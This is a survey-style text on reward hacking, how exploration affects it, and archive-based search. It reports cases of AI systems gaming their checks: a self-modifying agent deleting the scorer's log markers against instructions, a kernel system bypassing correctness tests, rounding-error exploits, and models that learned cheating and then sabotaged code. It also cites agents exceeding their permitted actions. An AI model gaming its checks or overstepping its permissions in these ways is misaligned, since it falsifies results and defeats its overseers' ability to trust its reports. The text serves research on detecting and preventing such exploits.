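Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a proxy could ever make the true result worse. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If $J_1$ is the proxy and $J_2$ the true reward, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ improves the proxy but makes the true result worse.

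Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives points only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either always or never cleans a given room. It gives no points for the kitchen, but it never ranks a worse choice above a better one.

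This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60% of the time and never cleans the kitchen, while another cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, 0.6 to 0.5, but its true value is lower, 0.6 to 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the agent can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. This is because the expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. When two rewards use different weights, some small change in behaviour will usually raise one sum and lower the other. The problem remains even if the agent is limited to policies that score close to the maximum, or to policies that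 are nearly deterministic.

For any finite set of policies, there is at least one unhackable proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward without treating them all as equal, but the designer may not have chosen it.

Under this definition, a proxy that is hackable on a small set of policies is also hackable on every larger set that contains them, because the two policies that make it hackable are still available. For exploration, this means that widening the set of policies can make an unhackable proxy hackable, but not the other way around.

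A hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. They call their definition arguably too strict because it counts a proxy as hackable even if its only flaw is that it gives too little reward to some excellent behaviour. In their example, a dishwashing agent could solve climate change but is very unlikely to discover how while learning to wash dishes. Their proofs also cover only environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step.

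*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is closer to what happens in practice, based on proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) formalises this by calling such a proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) likewise argues that an imperfect proxy causes trouble only when an optimiser can exploit its errors.

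### Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often a stronger version holds, in which the true reward first rises and then falls as an agent optimises the proxy more strongly. They used small artificial environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated worlds, and paired randomly chosen true rewards with proxies that differed from them to varying degrees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments.

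Their explanation represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a solid shape with flat sides, and each reward corresponds to a direction in which the return increases fastest. Training moves the policy in the proxy reward's direction until it reaches a side, then along that side.

A simplified case has two coordinates, $x$ for useful work and $y$ for a distraction, each between 0 and 1. The proxy is $x + 0.5y$ and the true reward is $x - 0.4y$.

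1. Training starts at (0, 0) and moves in the proxy's direction until it reaches the limit on useful work at (1, 0.5). The proxy is now 1.25 and the true reward 0.8.
2. It can still raise the proxy by increasing the distraction, so it continues to (1, 1). The proxy rises to 1.5, and the true reward falls to 0.6.

A smaller angle between the two directions makes such a reversal less likely. If the designer can put an upper limit on the angle, training can stop before any reversal, but in the experiments stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves a related result for language models: the true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation of the proxy gets stronger.

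These results concern how hard a program optimises, which is different from how widely it explores. Karwowski and colleagues used an algorithm that had a complete model of the environment, so it had nothing left to discover, and varied how strongly the policy favoured high-reward actions. An exploring agent's true reward could also fall because the agent has only just found the behaviour that the proxy overvalues.

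### More capable agents and sudden drops

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied what happens when agents become more capable. They designed nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID-19 restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy and measured the true reward separately. With larger networks, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those five it fell suddenly at a certain size.

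In one of the traffic tasks, the agent controls cars joining a highway. The true objective is a short average commute, but the proxy is high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars before the merge. Most cars were already on the highway and could then drive faster, so the average speed rose even though the stopped cars never got through. Tests of small networks alone would not have warned of this behavior.

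A simple comparison of the proxy and true rewards might not have given a warning either, because they were positively correlated in most of the tasks, including some where hacking occurred. The correlation was higher early in training than at the end, so a proxy can look accurate on an agent's early behaviour but be less accurate on the behaviour it eventually finds.

Pan and colleagues also varied training length, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. In the tasks they tested, more capable agents tended to earn less true reward. But they did not vary exploration, and a larger network may carry out a plan that a smaller one could not, even if both explore equally widely. In Riverraid, however, some agents found a bug that held the plane at the start of the level while the game continued, which earned them a high reward for surviving without shooting.

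Later work on language models also found that more training on a proxy can increase hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version of the same model with additional reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives the exploit rates as 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, but warns that they come from one model family and one set of tasks. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) followed models during training and found that the share of exploitative answers rose to 26% for flattery, 40% for excessive length and 42% for gaming code tests. The models' other answers did not shift in the same way.

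The evidence about model size is less consistent. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that hacking in one coding environment appeared only above a certain size. *EvalSafetyGap* does not infer any general effect of size from comparisons between models.

### Rewards that give exploration less to exploit

When an agent is rewarded only for reaching the real goal, it has no partial credit to exploit, so better exploration mostly helps it reach that goal. The remaining danger is an error in the test for success, such as the one that counted a hallucinated monster as the Oracle.

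Potential-based shaping, the extra reward described earlier from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), can guide the agent without letting it collect partial credit repeatedly. For example, suppose the potential $\phi$ is the number of markers a racing boat has passed on the current lap, with no discounting. The boat gains 1 point for moving from marker 3 to marker 4 and loses 1 point for moving back, so going back and forth earns nothing. If the designer rewarded forward moves without penalising backward ones, the boat would gain a point on every round trip.

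The same algebra applies to archives. Without discounting, every route from the starting state $s_0$ to a state $s$ earns the same total shaping reward, $\phi(s) - \phi(s_0)$. If all the states in a cell have the same potential, shaping cannot affect which route to that cell the archive keeps.

If the best policy was already a shortcut, however, helpful guidance may lead the agent to it sooner.

### Exploring out of a trap

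Poor exploration can also keep an agent using a bad strategy. *SAGE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to rewrite search queries so that a search system would find better documents. The reward measured how well the system ranked the relevant documents among its first ten results. Models trained with earlier methods tended to copy the original query. This was safe because the search system already handled that wording well, and even a sensible rewrite could lower the score.

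Wang and colleagues compared an instruction to leave the query unchanged if no better version was found with one that encouraged the model to try alternatives. They also tested a small penalty for copying. On a set of questions that require several facts, they found:

| Condition | Retrieval score | Queries changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious instruction | 0.671 | 50.9% |
| Exploratory instruction | 0.694 | 95.1% |
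| Exploratory instruction and penalty | 0.692 | 99.8% |

The exploratory instruction raised both the share of changed queries and the score. The penalty raised the share of changed queries further but slightly lowered the score, perhaps because some queries could not be improved. Because the penalty also changed the reward, only the first two rows come close to isolating the effect of exploration. Even between those two rows, the new instruction may have affected how the model interpreted its task as well as how many alternatives it tried.

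Wang and colleagues describe the copying as reward hacking. By the definition used here, it is closer to the behaviour of the motionless Pitfall agent, because good rewrites earned more of the same reward than copying did. The model was stuck at a mediocre score until exploration helped it improve.

Physical control tasks show the same pattern. *PC-MLP* (2021) used a version of the hill-climbing car task described earlier. When the exploration bonus was too small, the agent settled for reducing the penalty for using its motor. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), an agent without a bonus learned to avoid all falls by letting the time run out. With a bonus, it fell more often but completed the task.

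### What decides between the two effects

The effect of wider exploration depends mainly on whether the intended behaviour earns more proxy reward than the shortcut. If it does, wider exploration can help an agent stuck in the shortcut find the intended behaviour instead. If the shortcut earns more, wider exploration makes the agent more likely to find the shortcut, and the agent then has no incentive to leave it.

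*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) provides a useful test of whether wider exploration finds more shortcuts. Çağatan and Zhao turned small grid games into text and trained language models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters to play them. Each game gives the agent an observed reward, and some also have a hidden score that measures what the designer wants.

In one game, a short route crosses a forbidden square. Crossing it always lowers the hidden score but lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present. The models learned to take the short route. Telling them to consider unexplored areas made them explore more at first, but they still settled on the short route once they found it.

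Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a failure of exploration, because the models never discovered the safe route. But the short route earns more observed reward when the supervisor is absent, so the models would have had no reason to take the safe route in that case even if they had discovered it. The largest model reached an observed reward of about 40, roughly the maximum, while its hidden score was only about 25. This suggests that it had explored well enough to maximise the observed reward, and that the gap between the two scores comes from the flaw in that reward.

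In another game, a boat is supposed to complete laps but is rewarded for crossing arrows in the right direction. Trained models moved back and forth over one arrow and earned about 22 points. Çağatan and Zhao estimate that about 50 points are possible, but a much larger model with no training on the game completed laps and earned only 24. If that result is typical, completing laps earns only slightly more than the shortcut, so better exploration would not have helped much.

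In a third game, the observed reward matches the real goal, and the failure is one of exploration. Models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into water, which ends the episode before they lose more reward by wandering. Reaching the goal would have earned far more. Only one training run, with the largest model, came close to the maximum reward.

A small entropy bonus left the models with the same bad strategies, and one ten times larger made their output incoherent. The bonus encourages random variation in individual words, which is a poor substitute for trying a different strategy and sticking with it.

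### Varying exploration alone

An experiment that measures how exploration affects shortcuts would have to keep the reward and the learning algorithm fixed, change only how the agent explores, and record both the proxy and the true result. Very few studies do this. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) changed only the exploration bonus but measured only game scores. *Position* (2024) varied the size of the bonus but did not look for shortcuts. Agents with a very small bonus got trapped, and those with a very large one practically ignored the task reward until the bonus had faded.

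A larger bonus doesn't always widen exploration either. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) shows that some bonuses keep rewarding an agent for random outcomes even after it has learned their distribution, as in the noisy television problem.

The study that comes closest, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, varied how often a language model tried certain shortcuts. The model answered mathematics problems, and its only reward came from a second language model acting as judge. Judges of this kind sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a single opening bracket or a bare claim to be correct. The researchers added 14 such answers to the model's earlier training data in different amounts, so that it would produce some more often than others. They then predicted which one it would exploit first from

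$$\text{exposure} = \text{how often the model gives the answer} \times \text{how often the judge accepts it}$$

If an answer makes up 4% of the model's output and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, its exposure is 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.024. In a training step with 256 answers, that is about 6 rewarded answers.

The model exploited the judge in 12 of 36 main runs. In all 12, the first answer it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified 6 of these answers, and how often the model gave each answer would have identified only 2. Exposure also predicted correctly in all six further runs with two worthless answers.

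The model had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for the shortcut answer before exploitation became established. Without the added training data, only 19 of 174,760 answers matched any of the 14 patterns. Even if the judge had accepted every matching answer, collecting 234 rewards at that rate would have taken about 8,400 training steps, and the runs lasted 300. A method that keeps an archive needs to find a shortcut only once to retain it, so rarity protects such methods much less.

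Exploitation became more common as more data was added, occurring in none of 112 cases at the lowest level, 2 of 112 at the middle level and 7 of 112 at the highest. This trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The researchers directly changed how often the model tried each shortcut, so the experiment doesn't show how much a particular exploration method would change that frequency.

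The difficulty of the task also mattered. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, because the training method compares each answer with seven others to the same question. If the judge accepts a fraction $q$ of the answers in a group, each accepted answer pushes the model with a strength of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers on hard problems, which gives a successful shortcut a strength of about 1.9. On easy problems they accepted about 64%, which gives a strength of 0.7. A successful shortcut therefore has a much stronger influence when honest success is rare, as it is in the sparse-reward tasks that most need better exploration.

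## Archive search with language models, and the exploits it finds

Searching with an archive requires choosing which states to keep, which to return to and what to try on arrival. Go-Explore used hand-written rules for the first two choices and explored mostly at random. A language model can make all three choices. It can also write the archive's entries, such as partial answers to a mathematics problem or complete programs. These entries are usually scored automatically, and a search can find ones that score well without doing the task.

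### Letting a model pick the promising states

Lu, Hu and Clune (2024), in *Intelligent Go-Explore*, kept Go-Explore's loop but handed its decisions to GPT-4:

1. The program shows the model a numbered list of archived states, and the model picks the most promising one.
2. The program restores that state, and the model chooses a short series of actions. The prompt lists the actions it has already tried there.
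3. The model decides whether each new state is different enough, and relevant enough to the task, to go into the archive. In larger environments the program adds every state and the model removes those that no longer matter.

Nobody has to define cells, which would be difficult for a game that describes its rooms in sentences.

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Intelligent Go-Explore solved all 100 test problems within 150 operations each, and was on average 70.8% faster than depth-first search, which follows one sequence of moves to its end before backing up. This search is small, with at most 1,152 sequences to try, and the other tasks need longer plans. In BabyAI, an agent that sees only part of a grid follows instructions such as putting one object next to another. In TextWorld, the agent explores rooms and handles objects by typing commands.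 Intelligent Go-Explore was the only method tested that found the coin in TextWorld's Coin Collector game, usually by the shortest path.

Lu and colleagues then replaced the model's decisions one at a time. The table shows success rates:

| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI, "put next to" | TextWorld, Cooking Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model makes every decision | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Random choice of state | 96% | 48% | 76% |
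| Every state kept | 93% | 64% | 64% |
| Random actions | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| All three changes | 61% | 4% | 0% |
| Classic Go-Explore with visit counts | 38% | 4% | 0% |

Choosing good actions mattered most. The model's choice of state also helped in the two longer tasks, although the margins of error reach 20 percentage points with 25 runs per task. Without the list of actions already tried, success in the Game of 24 fell to 33%, because the model kept repeating actions.

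The bottom row is weak evidence on whether choosing states with a model works better than choosing them by visit counts. Classic Go-Explore also takes random actions, which alone were enough to ruin the results in the Cooking Game. It had only 250 steps per task in BabyAI, compared with billions of frames on Atari. The comparison with random state choice is a cleaner test of the model's judgement.

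In these experiments GPT-4 was used only to judge where to search, and the game's outcome determined whether the agent succeeded. A poor judgement could therefore waste steps but could not cause a failure to be counted as a success.

### Restarting in the middle of a solution

Language models that learn mathematics by reinforcement learning usually receive a reward only for a correct final answer. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (Zheng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) addresses this sparse reward with FR3E, a method inspired by *First return, then explore*. FR3E goes back to points in a solution where the model was unsure how to continue and tries other continuations from there.

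The model first writes a complete solution. For each position $k$, the program measures the model's uncertainty about the next token (a word or word fragment) by its entropy:

$$H_k = -\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid q, t_{<k}) \log \pi(v \mid q, t_{<k})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $t_{<k}$ is the text so far, and the sum runs over every token $v$ the model could write next. The program cuts the solution at the positions with the highest entropy and has the model write several new endings from each cut. The value $V(S_j)$ of the partial solution $S_j$ is the share of its new endings that are correct. This turns a single reward at the end into a series of estimates that show where the reasoning improved or went wrong.

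These values also adjust how strongly the model learns from the endings at each cut. The program multiplies the usual training signal by

$$\alpha_j = \frac{1}{\exp\big(V(S_j) - V(S_{j-1})\big)}$$

If a quarter of the endings from one cut are correct and three-quarters of those from the next cut are, $\alpha_j$ is about 0.61, so the model learns less from a stretch that already goes well. If the share falls from three-quarters to a quarter, $\alpha_j$ is about 1.65. Zheng and colleagues intend this to keep the model from settling too early on one way of solving a problem.

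Across eight mathematics benchmarks, FR3E achieved higher average accuracy than an improved version of GRPO, a common training method that compares several full answers to the same question. Using FR3E instead raised the average from 54.3% to 57.3% for a general model with 7 billion parameters and from 62.5% to 65.6% for one with 32 billion. A 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in mathematics gained less, from 58.5% to 60.3%, and did not improve on the AIME24 competition problems.

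FR3E and GRPO did not use the same amount of computation. Zheng and colleagues say an exact match is not feasible because FR3E generates many partial answers, while GRPO generates whole ones. The comparison also can't show that uncertain positions are better places to restart than random ones, because the GRPO runs had no restarts.

Zheng and colleagues attribute part of the gain to higher entropy during training, which they take as a sign of healthier exploration. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) gives reasons to doubt this. Among the training methods it compares, one finished with some of the lowest entropy and some of the highest accuracy, while another kept more entropy without reaching the best accuracy. Overall entropy does not distinguish a model that is uncertain between two correct approaches from one that is uncertain between two mistakes.

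FR3E borrows Go-Explore's return step more than its archive, because FR3E's restart points come from an answer the model has just written. It also relies on the final check at every restart point. If a wrong answer could pass that check, the partial solutions leading to it would look valuable.

### An archive of self-modifying agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine stores whole programs. Each entry in its archive is a coding agent, which consists of a fixed language model and the code that gives the model its tools and instructions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one simple agent and repeated these steps:

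1. Select a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have produced few working offspring.
2. Have the parent study logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, propose an improvement and edit its own code.
3. Test the new agent on a benchmark.
4. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

Go-Explore keeps only the best route to each cell, whereas this archive keeps every working agent and gives each some chance of being selected. This helps when scores are deceptive. In the main run, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

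After the search produced 80 new agents, the best score on a subset of SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs to repair, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Versions of the search that always modified the latest agent, or always used the original agent to write the modifications, did worse. The best SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, although the search had not used Polyglot to select it. This is good evidence that the agent had become better at programming, not just at SWE-bench.

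The 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by how productive an agent's whole lineage is, so an agent with a modest score can still be a good parent.

### The perfect score of agent 114

Zhang and colleagues found an exploit when they gave the same system a different goal, which was to produce an agent that no longer reported results for tests it hadn't run. With very long inputs, the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out what looked like a software test and its results without running anything. In one case it listed six passed tests, none of which had been run.

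They therefore had the agent's code add markers to its log whenever it actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks and could score up to 2 points on each, half for avoiding this and half for using tools throughout.

In a run of 150 iterations, agent 96 averaged 1.67 points and partly solved the problem by improving logging and removing some of the invented results. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, but it still invented tool results. It had removed the log markers that the scorer needed to detect them, despite instructions not to change the markers.

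Comments in the new code describe the change as a switch to a more structured log format. We can't tell from this whether the model meant to defeat the check. The search could have found the exploit either way, because any edit that removed the markers would have earned the same score.

The researchers recognised the exploit when they examined the modification that produced the score. They had already hidden the scoring functions from the agents, and report that such exploits were more frequent when the agents could see them. Exploits were still possible because the agents could edit the log used for scoring. Since the archive keeps a record of every change, the researchers could trace the fault to a single edit. The archive also still contained Agent 96, whereas in Montezuma's Revenge a trajectory that exploited the treasure room curse could replace one that reached the same cell without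 it.

### Fast kernels that skipped the test

Sakana AI built the AI CUDA Engineer to speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a graphics processor. The system translates an operation from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into a kernel and then tries to make it faster. A scorer checks that the kernel's output matches PyTorch's and measures how long the kernel takes to run.

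*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes an "innovation archive" of hundreds of working kernels. Several language models propose new kernels after seeing up to five earlier ones that passed the check, arranged from slowest to fastest. For a new operation, the system also adds archived kernels for similar operations to the prompt. The system uses stored kernels as examples, whereas Go-Explore restores a stored state and continues from it.

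The paper, dated 20 February 2025, reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's for 186 of 250 operations, with a median speedup of 1.52 times among those. It claimed speedups of 50 times or more for a few operations.

Outsiders soon tested the kernels and could not confirm the claims. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that within days Sakana acknowledged a memory exploit in its evaluation code, which had let the system avoid the correctness check in some cases. Sakana also said the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, and that it had strengthened its tests.

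Faults in the benchmark, KernelBench, made this easier. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that its test ran the reference program before the candidate, so a candidate could obtain the correct result without computing it. The paper also found kernels with ordinary programming errors that passed because the test did not vary conditions such as the shape of the data, so a wrong kernel with a good score is not necessarily an exploit.

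In a revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) show how much these faults affected the results. They ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times without the tasks they considered contaminated. Some of the fake speedups were between 50 and 120 times, and a single fake speedup of 100 times raises an average over 200 tasks by about 0.5.

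The archive may have made the cheating worse, although neither paper tests this. A kernel that cheats successfully appears correct and very fast, so the program could place it last in the list of examples that the models use to infer what makes kernels faster.

Lange and colleagues replaced the benchmark with one that tests each kernel on varied inputs and starting conditions and measures its speed in several ways. They also had language models screen the kernels for errors before the hardware test. On the new benchmark, the best kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's in the forward pass, the stage in which a neural network computes its output.

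### Geometry with rounding errors

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, applies the same kind of search to mathematics. It keeps a database of programs and their scores, partly modelled on MAP-Elites, and language models rewrite the better ones. A program written by the user checks and scores each result.

The mathematician Terence Tao, who worked with AlphaEvolve on a large set of problems, described in November 2025 how readily it found weaknesses in the scoring programs. In one problem, the researchers wanted a polygon in which every corner is equally distant from four other corners. The scoring program accepted distances as equal if they agreed to within a tiny rounding error. AlphaEvolve placed many of the corners almost on top of one another, so that the differences between the distances fell within that margin.

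The trick was visible in the points themselves, because a mathematician can see that such a figure does not answer the question. Tao recommends exact arithmetic or cautious limits on rounding errors, and says that designing a scorer without such weaknesses takes considerable human effort. Mathematics has an advantage over most programming tasks because a correct answer often has a precise definition, even when the first scorer implements it incorrectly.

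### When the scorer is a language model

In the examples so far, ordinary code computed the scores. A language model can score things that are hard to define in code, but a search can exploit its mistakes too. Dharna and colleagues describe two searches based on MAP-Elites in which this happened.

ACES was designed to fill an archive with varied programming puzzles. One language model wrote the puzzles, and another labelled each one with the skills it required, which determined its place in the archive. When the researchers started the archive with only three puzzles, the first model began to add comments that listed advanced skills as required, even when the code was simple. The second model copied those skills into its labels. Most of the archive filled up and appeared diverse, but much of its content was irrelevant code. The researchers then showed the labelling model only the code, without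 comments.

In Go-Explore's terms, this exploit attacked the definition of a cell. Filling cells was itself the goal, so mislabelled puzzles counted as success.

Rainbow Teaming had a fault in its score instead. The system searched for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, so that developers could find its weaknesses. A classifier estimated the probability that each answer was unsafe, and the archive kept the prompts with the highest estimates. Some prompts were so unusual that the classifier labelled safe answers to them as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that did not work. The researchers switched to a judge that compares two answers, which was harder to exploit.

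### What a pretrained model already knows

Go-Explore found the treasure room curse by chance in runs of about a billion frames, while the Darwin Gödel Machine produced its exploit within 150 modifications. The two tasks are too different to compare exactly, but there is good reason to expect finding exploits in software to take less search when a language model proposes the changes.

Suppose an exploit requires a particular sequence of 30 tokens, and a random search picks each token from a list of 1,000. The search would succeed about once in $10^{90}$ attempts. A language model trained on a lot of code, including discussions of faulty tests, might write an equivalent exploit once in 1,000 attempts. Sampling a few thousand programs from the model would then probably find it.

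But some shortcuts are rare even for models with general knowledge of programming. In the experiment by Lyu, Zhao and Qin described in the previous section, a model almost never produced the worthless answers that fooled its judge until the researchers added them to its training data.

Prior knowledge can also favour the intended behaviour. Dharna and colleagues describe a Minecraft experiment in which OpenAI trained an agent on videos of people playing and then rewarded it for obtaining items. A glitch could make an item appear in the agent's inventory without the agent having made it, and the reward counted these items. The agent learned to use the glitch, which left it without a real crafting table and unable to make even a simple pickaxe.

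Another version had additional training on only the first few minutes of human games, in which players nearly always make basic tools. It did not get stuck exploiting the glitch. The researchers suggest that it already had a strong tendency to craft properly, which led it to better tools and higher rewards. This tendency could protect the agent here because proper crafting eventually earned more reward than the glitch.

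### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

Unlike an Atari agent trained on a single game, a language model uses the same network for all its tasks, so what it learns from exploiting a bug in one task may affect its behaviour in others.

In a November 2025 study, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave a pretrained model information about exploits instead of waiting for it to discover them. Researchers trained the model further on artificial documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then gave it reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own production training. In another version, they supplied the information in the prompt instead of through the documents.

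The models learned to cheat, and they also showed more misaligned behaviour in tests unrelated to passing the coding tasks. For example, they cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code.

Misalignment increased when training rewarded the model for using the exploits, and two comparisons help to identify that reward as the cause. Learning about exploits from the documents did not by itself increase misalignment. Neither did reinforcement learning on the same coding tasks when the researchers penalised cheating.

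The researchers supplied these exploits, so the study does not measure how often a model would discover them without help. It also does not show that every model that cheats in training becomes misaligned, and the production models Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 showed no misalignment on the same tests. The result matters for archive search mainly if developers later train a model on what the search finds. An exploit in an archive of kernels produces false speed measurements, but rewarding a model for similar exploits could change how it behaves on other tasks.

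### Rates of reward hacking in coding tasks

Published rates of reward hacking vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *EvalSafetyGap* advises against comparing numbers from different protocols. The evaluation group METR has reported cases of frontier models exploiting their tests, which the paper treats as examples, not as estimates of how common this is.

Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, cite three results that look similar but have different meanings:

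| Measurement | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon, 2026 | 10.2% of attempts | An agent's attempt bypassed the check on its work |
| A test of agents with vague instructions for managing software systems, 2026 | 55.8–67.8% of runs | The agent went beyond the actions it was allowed to take |
| A re-examination of SWE-bench, 2026 | 7.8% of patches | A repair counted as correct but failed the developers' own tests |

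Only the SWE-Marathon figure clearly concerns reward hacking, because an agent can exceed its permissions without gaining reward, and a faulty repair can pass a weak test by accident. Fu and colleagues quote the 10.2% without naming the models tested or giving the rule for identifying a bypass, so it doesn't show that agents cheat in a tenth of all coding tasks. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* rates given earlier come from a different set of tasks.

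What a score means also depends on how strict the check is. In Incident-Arena, agents have an hour to repair a live software system with a planted fault. An agent passes only if the system works under continued traffic, the repair survives a restart and protected data remains intact. An agent that cleared the error by discarding the waiting requests would fail, although a simpler check might have counted this as a repair. Fu and colleagues ran ten combinations of model and software three times on each of 20 tasks at every available level of reasoning, for 3,000 attempts. The best combination passed 64.3% of the time.

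*EvilGenie* (2025) found much more reward hacking on programming problems with ambiguous instructions. Some of these problems had several valid answers but a test that accepted only one, chosen arbitrarily, while others had tests that contradicted the instructions. Cheating was almost the only way to pass. The researchers identified nine such problems, seven with the help of GPT-5 and two by reading the agents' attempts. A benchmark with many faulty problems could therefore overstate how often a model would cheat on sound ones.

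In other cases, the agent looks up the answer instead of working it out. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, audited coding benchmarks built from old public software projects. Most of the reward hacking it found used the web or the project's version history, both of which may contain the official solution. One agent found the original fix in the history and applied it unchanged. The code was correct, so more tests would not have revealed the shortcut.

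## Detecting and removing shortcuts

A designer can act against shortcuts before the search, during it, between the search and policy training, or after training. Acting early takes little effort, but the designer must know about the fault in advance. The fault is easier to see later, but by then a policy may have learned to exploit it.

### Repairing the reward and the environment

The usual remedy, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call patching in *MONA*, is to change the reward once someone notices bad behaviour, so that the behaviour is no longer rewarded. Repairing the environment works the same way. A repair protects every later run without restricting legitimate exploration, but it removes only the faults that someone has noticed. Skalse and colleagues proved that an imperfect proxy is almost never safe against every possible policy.

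Designers can find more faults in advance by running a search for that purpose. Lu, Georgescu and Verwey (2022), in *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing*, used Go-Explore's exploration phase to find places in a game that players can reach but shouldn't, and places they should be able to reach but can't. Their program compares the search results with the game's navigation mesh, a map of the surfaces where computer-controlled characters can walk:

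1. Sixteen characters take random actions, and the program stores each position that is more than a metre from all stored ones.
2. Every 128 steps, the program returns the characters to stored positions. It favours positions that are rarely visited, close to an unreached part of the mesh, or both.
3. At the end, it flags stored positions more than 3 metres from the mesh as possible holes in the map, and unreached parts of the mesh as possible blockages.

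On a map 100 metres across, the search consistently found two bugs the researchers had planted. One let the character climb the boundary wall and fall off the map, and the other let it walk into a solid block. Each run took about half an hour. On a city map 1.5 kilometres across, the search covered the mesh in 10 hours on one machine and found places where the character could escape. An agent with random network distillation and random actions without an archive both made little progress there.

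The mesh describes the intended behaviour without relying on any reward, but it covers only where a character should be. Checking against it would not detect the treasure room curse, because the character is standing in a room it is supposed to reach.

### Looking for collisions

Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, used the same kind of search on a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. The search controls the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. Its goal is to find the most likely sequence of events that ends in a collision. The reward at each step is

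$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if there is a collision} \\ -\alpha - \beta d & \text{if time runs out without one} \\ -M(a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is a large penalty, $d$ is the final distance between car and pedestrian, and $M(a)$ measures how unusual the action $a$ is. Setting $\beta$ to zero removes the hint about distance. The reward is then both sparse and deceptive, because unusual actions cost points but a collision may be impossible without them.

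Koren and Kochenderfer compared Go-Explore with PPO and with Monte Carlo tree search, a planner that builds a tree of possible futures. They ran each method for 100 iterations.

| Scenario | Pedestrian starts | Distance hint | Steps | PPO | Tree search | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 m from lane centre | Yes | 50 | Collision | Collision | Collision |
| Medium | 6 m from lane centre | No | 50 | None | Collision | Collision |
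| Hard | 6 m from lane centre | No | 100 | None | None | Collision |

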